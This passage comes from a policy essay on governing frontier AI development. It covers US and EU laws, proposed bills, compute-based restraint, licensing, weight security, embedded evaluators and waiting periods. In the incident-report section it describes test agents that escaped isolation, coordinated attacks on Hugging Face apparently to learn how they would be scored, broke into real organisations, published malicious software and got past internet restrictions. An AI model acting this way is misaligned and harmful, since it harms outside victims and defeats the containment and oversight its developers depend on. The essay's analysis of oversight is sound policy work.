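Governments often create safety agencies after a disaster. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, followed a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines what American law would allow if the government wanted to act earlier on AI. An agency that approves models before release would need a new act of Congress, because courts expect Congress to authorise such major powers explicitly. Even then, the ordinary process for writing rules may be too slow.

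The US Constitution would also make it easier to give an agency power over models than over the ideas behind them. Mark and Scher think that its protection of free speech probably covers algorithms but not weights, and that a licensing scheme for models would probably survive a challenge. An order to keep research secret would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

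Forrest wanted the agency, or a separate commission, to monitor military work too. He pointed to the government's poor record of policing itself in nuclear power and its biological defence programme. Some of the monitors would need security clearances, and the public would have to rely on their word. Such monitoring is still better than leaving the laboratories most likely to build weapons unmonitored.

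### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to prepare for mirror organisms, a danger that is probably years away. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins use left-handed amino acids and natural DNA uses right-handed sugars, and a mirror organism would reverse both.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which they thought were at least a decade away. Some of the scientists had previously worked towards making one. Immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. It might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with few natural checks. The group asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders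 not to support the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

At meetings in California, Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should make a complete mirror organism, but disagreed about the steps leading up to one. A mirror ribosome, for example, would make mirror proteins. It could help companies produce drugs that the body breaks down slowly, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell. At the end of 2025, no treaty required restraint, which still depended on the choices of scientists and funders.

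Not creating mirror bacteria sacrifices little at this stage. No company sells them and no patient depends on them, so the main losses are scientific knowledge and perhaps some cheaper drugs. More would be lost if the restrictions extended to mirror molecules, which already have uses, and the 2024 group wanted that research to continue. The target is also fairly easy to define, because an organism either has reversed molecules or does not. AI regulators have neither advantage, because companies have already invested heavily in more capable models and nobody has defined as clearly which models should never exist. Even for mirror life, pressure from funders would do little to stop a hostile government or a rich private laboratory.

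### What AI law does so far

Most of the AI law now in force deals with disclosure. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires frontier AI companies to publish safety reports, according to Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026). The law also requires them to report serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out that the major companies already claimed to do much of this.

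Legislators narrowed the bill to reduce opposition. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, they dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030 and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can recommend changes each year, but the legislature has to make them, so the trigger is slow to update.

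*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), defends California's SB 53 as a way of gathering evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the reasons for them, and officials check the claims. This is a good answer to the early half of Collingridge's dilemma, because officials learn about the risks without having to guess the right rules first. But SB 53 gives California no power to stop a training run, so officials could learn of a danger and still have to wait for a new law.

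An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further. It would have required safety protocols before training began, a way to shut models down, and outside audits, according to a second California Assembly analysis. It would also have banned the release or use of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, though he agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

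New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours (Mondaq, April 2026). It creates a state oversight office but, like SB 53, gives the state no power to halt training. Singer and colleagues describe Illinois's SB 315 as another law that follows California's approach.

The European Union's AI Act has the clearest notice requirement. Since August 2025, developers have had to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, 10^25 floating-point operations of training compute. Developers at this level must also look for and reduce large-scale risks, secure their models and report serious incidents. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year after these duties. The Commission can order a company to withdraw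 a model from the European market, but this power does not extend to training.

Newsom's proposals of 18 November 2026 would go much further than SB 53. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement and order an emergency shutdown. The Arabic-language newspaper Al Bayan reported that companies would have to prepare ways to stop training, disable AI agents and cut off access. The state would act only if a company could not or would not contain a grave danger, but its order would stay in force while the company appealed. According to the plan, a shutdown may not reach models already running on outside servers, which is a good reason to have the shutdown power early.

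The FRONTIER Act began in Congress in July as a bipartisan bill. The original version would have let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, released a revision on 19 November that would let more protective state laws stand, Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reported. The other main sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

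*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised bill with two newer ones. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but FRONTIER contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies and let officials limit how quickly capabilities grow.

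| Law or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop development |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | None over training |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | None over training |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Can remove a model from the market |
| California's November proposals | Draft legislation | Emergency shutdown, including training; limits on self-improvement |
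| Revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed in Congress | Can block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed in Congress | Can refuse permission to release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Emergency halts and limits on the pace of progress |

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, but its emergency powers would take effect almost immediately. If capability doubles every four months, it would grow about 23-fold during that delay. The bill's limits on pace would then apply to models far more capable than those that existed when it was drafted.

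Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a weaker alternative, which Anthropic shared with members of Congress. The government would have to ask a federal judge to block a model, and could do so only over a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. These conditions would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but the power would be hard to use before the breakthrough, when the danger is still uncertain.

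None of the proposals is certain to pass. Newsom wanted the California legislation passed within 30 days, before he left office, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. His elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with legislators on it. In Washington, President Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would need considerable Republican support.

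Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, expects that only another shocking incident would produce such a majority. He wants people to draft good legislation now, because politicians may have only days or weeks to choose a response after the incident. Drafting a bill in advance takes few resources, and the bill can specify when the emergency powers expire, a detail that angry legislators might neglect.

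### Keeping restraint possible

A government that delays the decision to stop AI development may lose the ability to do so. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) examined how this could happen. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from AI. He assumed that governments would ban training above a compute threshold, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Existing models could stay in use.

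The plan concentrates on training because training is easier to find than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but only a few to run. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many machines, and a developer cannot reliably prove that it has deleted them all. If somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would have to watch every small cluster that could run it. Barnett also counts models that could help build a dangerous successor as catastrophically dangerous, so he draws the line well before AI systems can cause a catastrophe directly.

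He rated 15 ways of losing control by how easily governments could recover:

| Rating | How governments could lose control |
|---|---|
| Reversible | Somebody defeats the chip monitoring; AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspection; states fail to deter or punish violations |
| Difficult to reverse | Governments lose track of existing chips or of new chip production; developers learn to spread training across small sites; research restrictions fail; society comes to depend on AI; geopolitical changes make agreement harder |
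| Almost impossible to reverse | Training methods keep getting more efficient; new techniques make compute limits ineffective; somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model; somebody releases such a model; somebody releases an AI system that can survive without human help |

The political losses are mostly reversible because governments can change their minds, but knowledge and copied files are much harder to take back. These ratings are Barnett's judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, he rates losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, but also writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible.

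Gains in training efficiency may determine how long regulators have to prepare. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100 times as much compute as a small, unmonitored cluster can supply. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between three and 60 each year. The small cluster would be able to train the model after a little over four years at the low rate, or a little over one year at the high rate. Better chips would shorten both periods. Lowering the compute threshold for monitoring would not help if inspectors could no longer find the clusters.

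Barnett saw no clear sign that would tell governments they were about to pass a point of no return, so he recommended acting early. His measures are meant to cost little now and leave the larger decision open:

- Find existing stocks of AI chips, act against smuggling, and require new chips to report their location. Encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
- Keep chip production in a few places, partly through export controls on manufacturing equipment.
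- Pay for research into monitoring that can distinguish training from ordinary use.
- Require developers to report capabilities, incidents and chip stocks, and protect employees who expose problems. Audits and resident inspectors could follow.
- Begin talks between the United States and China, including exchanges of information about data centres and capabilities.

The reporting duties would impose little burden, and SB 53 already contains some of them. The chip measures have more serious drawbacks than the list suggests. Steering small users towards rented computing would give a few cloud companies more power, and chips that must report their location would raise privacy and security concerns. These drawbacks are still modest compared with those of shutting down an industry, and most of the measures would be useful to a government that never imposed a ban. The restrictions on research are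 harder to prepare for. They would come later in Barnett's plan, and in the United States they would raise the free-speech problem that Mark and Scher identified.

### Whether to prohibit instead

Forrest rejected a ban partly because small laboratories could hide. He also thought a ban would have to cover a large share of science, since many fields could lead to an assembler, and that a ban only in democracies would make a country without a free press more likely to build one first. Common Dreams reported that Amodei made a similar argument about AI on 30 November 2026. He called a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might overtake the democracies and AI offers great benefits. He also believed developers could build AI safely, and said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

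Amodei nevertheless wanted to slow down. Besides the power to block unsafe models, he proposed risk assessments before training and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company used a powerful new model to develop its successor. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thought the waiting periods were too short to prevent a dramatic acceleration. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI liked many of the proposals but doubted that Anthropic would support them in Congress, because it had promoted a much weaker bill there.

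Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, it would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. Companies could not train or modify these systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until the department had its staff and safety rules in place. The bill would also permanently ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison. Both the House and Senate versions are in committee.

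This bill would pause development of the technology until rules for it are in place. But the length of the pause would depend on who is in power. An administration hostile to AI could prolong it by hiring slowly, and a friendly one could end it by adopting weak rules.

Barnett's argument gives the best reason for prohibiting a capability before it exists. Forrest's plan allows for the breakthrough because he expected guards and inspectors to contain the danger until engineers finished a sealed laboratory. If nobody can contain a model or prove that its copies are gone, Phase 2 could last indefinitely, and preventing the breakthrough may be the only reliable protection. Forrest's point about hidden laboratories is weaker for AI while training needs thousands of chips. Supporters of a ban have reason to act soon, because his point will become stronger as training gets cheaper.

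His point about other countries still applies, because an American ban would not bind China. Barnett accepted that lasting restraint would need international verification. Supporters of a ban can reply that the United States has to be willing to stop before it can ask anyone else to, and that winning a race to build an uncontrollable system would not make a country safe. That reply is convincing if the system would be uncontrollable, which Amodei disputes.

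Some critics oppose any early action because the first rules may target the wrong risks. Singer and colleagues warn that premature action can entrench ineffective policies, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of clumsy laws against cloning and stem-cell research, which scientists easily worked around. The Sanders and Casar bill is vulnerable to this objection. Its definition of superintelligence is hard to test before training, and its compute threshold would become outdated, like any compute threshold, though the new department could adjust it each year.

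Supporters of a ban can cite the same uncertainty as a reason to oppose case-by-case regulation. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. Official approval might then reassure the public while companies continued dangerous work.

The risk of choosing the wrong rules is greatest for detailed safety requirements and permanent definitions. It is much smaller for notice, incident reports and chip records, which help officials discover the risks. Officials also do not need to predict which danger will come first to have an emergency power to halt training. A legislature undecided about a ban could pass these measures now and leave the thresholds to an agency that can change them quickly.

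## Controlling the work before it can be contained

In Phase 2, no laboratory can reliably contain the work, so the regulator has to control who does it, where they do it and how fast they go. It can license people and sites, guard against theft, put inspectors inside laboratories, require reports when something goes wrong, and order developers to stop or slow down. In 2026 AI companies tried versions of most of these controls on themselves, with mixed results.

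### Licences for people and sites

The closest working example of a Phase 2 licence is the US Federal Select Agent Program, which covers several dozen dangerous pathogens and toxins, including the organisms that cause anthrax, plague and Ebola. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it together. It began as a control on shipments, after a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by post in 1995. Congress extended it to possession after anthrax letters killed five people in 2001.

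Any university, company or government laboratory that wants to keep, use or send one of these agents must register and list the agents, the rooms and everybody with access. The FBI checks each of those people, and the law bars some, such as those with serious criminal convictions. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess whether its staff are suitable and keep monitoring them. Hospitals that find a listed agent while diagnosing a patient are exempt if they report it and promptly destroy the sample or hand it over.

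A registration lasts up to three years. Inspectors visit before granting or renewing one, and sometimes arrive unannounced in between. They check the containment equipment, locks, training records, inventories and emergency plans. When they find problems, they usually order corrections and rarely suspend a whole site. In the best-known case, the CDC stopped all select agent work in 2007 at Texas A&M University, which had failed to report that a worker caught brucellosis in 2006. A campaign group, rather than the inspectors, had uncovered the infection by requesting documents. The university later paid a $1 million fine.

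Licences let a regulator see who holds the dangerous material, and they keep out people with a known reason for exclusion. They offer little protection against a trusted insider. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from a scientist at the US Army's own biodefence institute, who was authorised to handle anthrax. He died before any trial, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Licensing also led some laboratories to destroy their collections to avoid the paperwork.

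A similar licence for AI would cover the data centres where developers train frontier models and the staff who can access the weights. Few sites would need one, which makes AI easier to license than biology. However, officials can look up a pathogen on a list, whereas they have to test a model to learn whether it belongs on one. An inspector can also compare the vials in a freezer with an inventory, but a similar check would not reveal that somebody had copied a model's weights.

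### Protecting weights from theft

Forrest wanted guards around both the assembler and the methods for making it. The equivalents in AI are the weights and the developer's *algorithmic secrets*, the training methods that let it build a better model with the same computing power. Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five levels of security for weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). They defined each level by the attacker it should stop:

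| Level | Attackers the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs with little money and a few days to spend |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminal groups, and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The same agencies when a theft is among their top priorities |

These are performance standards, but RAND also recommended specific steps, such as keeping copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. In 2024 its researchers thought no developer could reach level 5 without years of work and help from national security agencies.

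Developers keep the details of their defences secret, so outsiders can only estimate how strong they are. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a standard designed to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees. It was not designed to stop sophisticated state attackers or insiders with privileged access, so it corresponds roughly to level 3. There is little public evidence that any leading developer has reached level 4, so a capable government could probably steal a frontier model if it tried hard enough.

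Anthropic has since tightened its defences. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar ones. It is replacing outside software with its own and has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were or how many remain. A failed attempt by a skilled team to steal the model weights would be better evidence that the defences work.

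Strong security slows research, because fewer people can work directly with the model and each experiment takes longer to approve. It also conflicts with selling the model, since a company with millions of customers has to run copies on many machines. A regulator could reduce this conflict by requiring the strongest security only for unreleased models and training methods. But theft of a released model would still matter, because a thief could remove its safeguards.

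These levels measure protection against people trying to gain access, not whether a model can get out, which was the problem in the summer of 2026.

### Inspectors on site

Forrest proposed stationing inspectors permanently at the most critical development centres during Phase 2 and sending roving inspectors to the others. They would be experts in the relevant fields and work in teams. To reduce the risk of corruption, the agency would pay them well and rotate them periodically. When they noticed a danger that the rules had missed, a quick procedure would extend the regulations to cover it. Forrest suggested a special tax on profit-making centres to help fund the system, and expected developers to have somewhat less paperwork in return.

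AI companies began a voluntary version in October 2026. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) had called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that every frontier company accept *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether the company followed its own safety practices during and after training, and report incidents. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

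Anthropic then brought in six researchers from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports the terms, citing TechCrunch. The researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without permission. Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of Anthropic's three access levels need the company's permission to publish.

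Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thought the comparison weakened the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would still leave some unread.

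An earlier METR project gives an idea of the workload. METR spent 11 weeks investigating one question at one company, how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The project was separate from the embedded programme, but METR again had unusual access, including internal data and staff interviews. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

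Outsiders could not have reached this result from public models alone. Much of the visible acceleration came from three unreleased models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October.

METR's access did not allow the public to check its work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made the findings harder to verify. But he argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show competitors how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument is reasonable, though it also protects Anthropic's commercial position. A government inspector could avoid some of the problem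 by reading the evidence in full and keeping it confidential, as bank examiners do.

The embedded evaluators' written terms are better than those of the earlier agreement, which let Anthropic redact anything that was not public. It is unclear how much this will help, since "model architecture" could cover many of the same secrets. Commenting on Amodei's later essay, Mowshowitz concluded that companies were already giving evaluators less than the full access they had promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

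Inspectors without legal power also depend on the company to act on what they find. METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report as part of the same project. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writing that, as of November, Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. METR could publish its disagreement, but it had no power to declare a threshold crossed or require stricter controls.

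Resident inspectors may also come to identify with the people they inspect. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that AI safety groups share so many funders and personal ties with Anthropic that their staff could not audit the industry independently. The piece relies heavily on insinuation, but the people qualified to evaluate frontier models do come from a small field. Forrest's rotation and good pay would help, as would public funding, a ban on moving straight from inspecting a company to working for it, and a rule that companies cannot choose their own evaluators.

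### Overseeing classified work

Governments will probably want to use a dangerous capability before they allow anybody else to. Forrest described two ways to oversee secret research. The government programme could write and enforce its own safety standards, under procedures set by law and with some oversight from Congress. Or a separate agency could check the programme's standards against the public ones and monitor compliance, using people with security clearances and varied opinions.

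Internal enforcement would keep secrets among fewer people and avoid conflict with the military. But the officials who want results would also decide whether the work was safe, and the public could not see their bad choices. Forrest leaned towards a separate agency, though he acknowledged it would mean unprecedented scrutiny of defence work.

The select agent programme has since provided that kind of scrutiny. In 2019 the CDC, a civilian agency, halted work with listed agents at the army's biodefence institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, after finding problems, including in how the institute treated waste water. The institute resumed work in stages after making repairs and changing its procedures. A civilian regulator can therefore halt a military laboratory's work, at least when the danger is a recognised pathogen and the law clearly gives the regulator that power.

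It can also miss a great deal. In 2015 a private laboratory discovered that the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah had sent it live anthrax. Dugway had been sending out supposedly dead samples for about a decade, and dozens of laboratories had received live ones. Staff believed that their method of killing the bacteria worked, so the normal controls on shipping a live agent did not apply. Monitors of classified AI would likewise need to run their own tests, because they would miss faulty procedures if they only checked that a programme had followed them.

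### Incident reports and the breaches of 2026

Inspectors cannot watch everything, so a regulator also needs developers to report what goes wrong. Laboratories in the select agent programme must immediately report a theft, a loss or a release, and they report well over a hundred possible releases in a typical year. Most involve minor exposures, and very few people fall ill. Regulators learn from these reports where equipment and procedures are failing while the consequences are still small.

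AI developers had several such failures in 2026. In the largest, from 11 to 13 July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation*, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them.

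This was a failure of laboratory containment. OpenAI had put the agents in an environment it believed was closed, and it did not notice in time that they had left. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible.

Anthropic disclosed its own breaches on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly. The incidents dated back to April. One model also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters.

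In each case engineers were testing models for dangerous hacking skills, as a careful developer should. People learn to contain the technology by experimenting with it, so Phase 2 generally involves experiments that take place before good containment exists. A regulator could require developers to run the riskiest tests only in approved facilities that are isolated from outside systems, with staff watching throughout. These tests would be slower and less realistic, but much less likely to harm people who had not agreed to take part.

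Incident reports depend on the developer noticing the incident. A legal deadline of 72 hours or 15 days from discovery does little good if the company takes months to discover what happened. Companies may even benefit from not looking very hard. A regulator can reduce this problem by setting monitoring standards, penalising companies that fail to detect obvious incidents and accepting reports from victims and employees. Hugging Face knew it was under attack before OpenAI knew who was responsible, so a shared reporting channel might have connected the two sooner.

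Companies might also hide incidents if every report leads to punishment. Regulators can treat prompt reports leniently while punishing concealment, as the CDC did when it shut down the work at Texas A&M. Publishing a detailed account of a breach might help somebody repeat it, so the regulator could receive the full account and publish only the scale, the consequences and the type of failure.

### Stopping for a while

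The breaches led to several voluntary pauses. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. This kind of training rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

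OpenAI had another failure on 20 September, 23 days after it restarted the large run. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a pause on all other training, tests and use with tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the pause to separate incidents over the summer, in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its instructions in internal tests.

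The companies lost time to these pauses during intense competition, so the pauses were more than symbolic. But the August pause evidently did not fix everything, and no outsider had to agree that it was safe to restart. By 17 November OpenAI was launching new models again.

The incidents also show that a power to stop training would be too narrow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were being tested, and a ban on new training would not have stopped them. A regulator therefore also needs authority over testing and internal use. It has to decide in advance what happens to existing models during a halt, since some may be running hospitals' software or defending networks.

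### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would make many of these controls compulsory. He believes companies can improve the industry by example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies often become more interested in the practice. But he does not think voluntary action is enough. Mathur reported his argument that one careless company could endanger the public even if most others followed good standards.

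His outline has five principles, and Anthropic has taken some steps of its own towards them:

| What the law would require | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|
| Developers assess risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | Delayed pretraining of its next model, and delayed full internal use of another for more tests |
| Agencies or licensed organisations test models and can block unacceptable ones | Allowed outside tests, but no outsider can block a model |
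| Every frontier company has embedded evaluators | Admitted six METR researchers |
| A much stronger model waits 60 to 90 days before helping to build its successor | Will try a 14-day wait |
| Models above set capability levels need matching safety and security | Raised its own standards for the next training run |

Risk assessment would begin earlier than under most existing rules, which focus on release. It would cover how well the model follows human intentions, whether people can monitor it and how well the developer can protect it. Mowshowitz supported the requirement but thought a company could easily satisfy it with an uninformative report. He noted that Anthropic already has a framework for complying with California's SB 53 and a separate safety policy of its own. Independent auditors would help if they could reject a bad assessment.

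The power to block would apply to training and internal use as well as release. It goes further than the draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress in October, which would require the government to convince a judge of a near-term danger. Amodei would instead let an agency decide through a defined administrative process, which would be faster. A company would still need a way to challenge a mistaken order, but the regulator could keep the model on hold during the appeal.

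The fifth principle would let an agency act before danger is imminent, by setting capability levels in advance and blocking models that reached them without adequate safeguards. Amodei preferred this to limits on training compute, which would restrict safe and dangerous models alike. He also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and courts to keep holding companies responsible for harm caused by carelessness, even if the companies had complied with the federal rules.

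### How a waiting period would work

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. The waiting period would slow recursive self-improvement and give researchers time to study each model before using it to help develop its successor.

The wait limits how many times a year one model can help to build the next:

maximum cycles per year = 365 ÷ length of the wait in days

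A 90-day wait would limit models to about four cycles a year, however quickly they worked, and a 60-day wait would limit them to about six. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26, which would hardly restrict anything at the moment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that the company may lengthen its wait over time.

Anthropic's recent models show how much the length of the wait matters. The company finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Suppose the first finished in mid-July and was strong enough for the rule to apply. A 90-day wait would have kept it from helping with the other two until mid-October, when most or all of that work was complete. With a 14-day wait, it could have helped with both from the end of July.

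The rule limits the number of cycles but not how much progress a developer makes in each. Engineers could keep working with older models during the wait, and a new model could do several months' work within days of its release from the restriction. Someone also has to decide when a model is "significantly" more capable. A developer could try to avoid the rule by training a series of slightly better models, each too small an improvement to count. Measuring improvement against the last model to complete a full wait would prevent this.

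Amodei would exempt some safety and security work from the wait, and Anthropic's rule has a similar exemption. This is sensible, because the delay is meant to let safety catch up. But research that helps people understand a model may also show them how to improve it, so inspectors would need to see what the exempt model was doing.

### Too weak, or too convenient for Anthropic

Critics who fear a catastrophe mostly object to what the plan would still allow. Yoon's complaint that the waits are too short is persuasive for the 14-day version, and even a 90-day wait would permit four rounds of self-improvement a year when research is already accelerating. An agency could lengthen the wait under Amodei's plan, but it would need some evidence that the existing wait was inadequate, and by then a more capable model might already exist.

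Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said no safety or security incident had caused it. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend it if the safety work was not good enough by January. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* adds that research continues on a smaller scale. One social media user, quoted by Hot Air, suggested that Anthropic had missed its schedule and was presenting the delay as restraint. But the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, which would be an odd response to an ordinary delay. METR's embedded researchers can check the reason for the delay and could publish what they find.

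Other critics think the rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had attacked an earlier version of Amodei's plan in August. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he predicted that companies would queue for approval of their models as drivers queue for a licence, and that large companies would come to control the regulator. Compliance costs do favour a rich incumbent, which can afford lawyers and evaluators that a new company cannot.

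The seriousness of this problem depends on which companies the law covers. Hot Air complains that sample legislation from Anthropic defined frontier models as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, which it says is about a hundredth of what today's largest models use. That definition could burden many smaller developers. But Anthropic's June framework combined the same threshold with a size test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. A law with both conditions would exempt most new companies, but it would also exempt a small developer with an exceptionally dangerous model. The regulator could keep a narrow power to cover such a developer after testing its model.

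In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but said nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. An agency that can block any advanced model could favour a president's friends, punish his critics or keep the best systems for the military. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons, giving senior officials fixed terms and having a court review decisions quickly would limit these abuses. These safeguards would also slow the agency down, so it makes sense to let it impose a short emergency halt immediately and require a fuller justification for a long one.

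Both groups have reason to care more about the eventual bill than about the essay. In a post quoted by Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Charlie Bullock of LawAI proposed a test in which somebody writes the strong federal bill that Amodei describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

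## Allowing commercial use while the danger remains

Phase 2 controls mostly apply inside the laboratory, but a regulator must also decide whether anything may leave it for sale. Forrest thought some trade could begin well before Phase 4. Sales would give developers a near-term reason to advance the technology, reduce the government's share of the cost, and give the public some early benefits. Like the sealed laboratories in Phase 3, legal sales would also give honest inventors less reason to work in secret.

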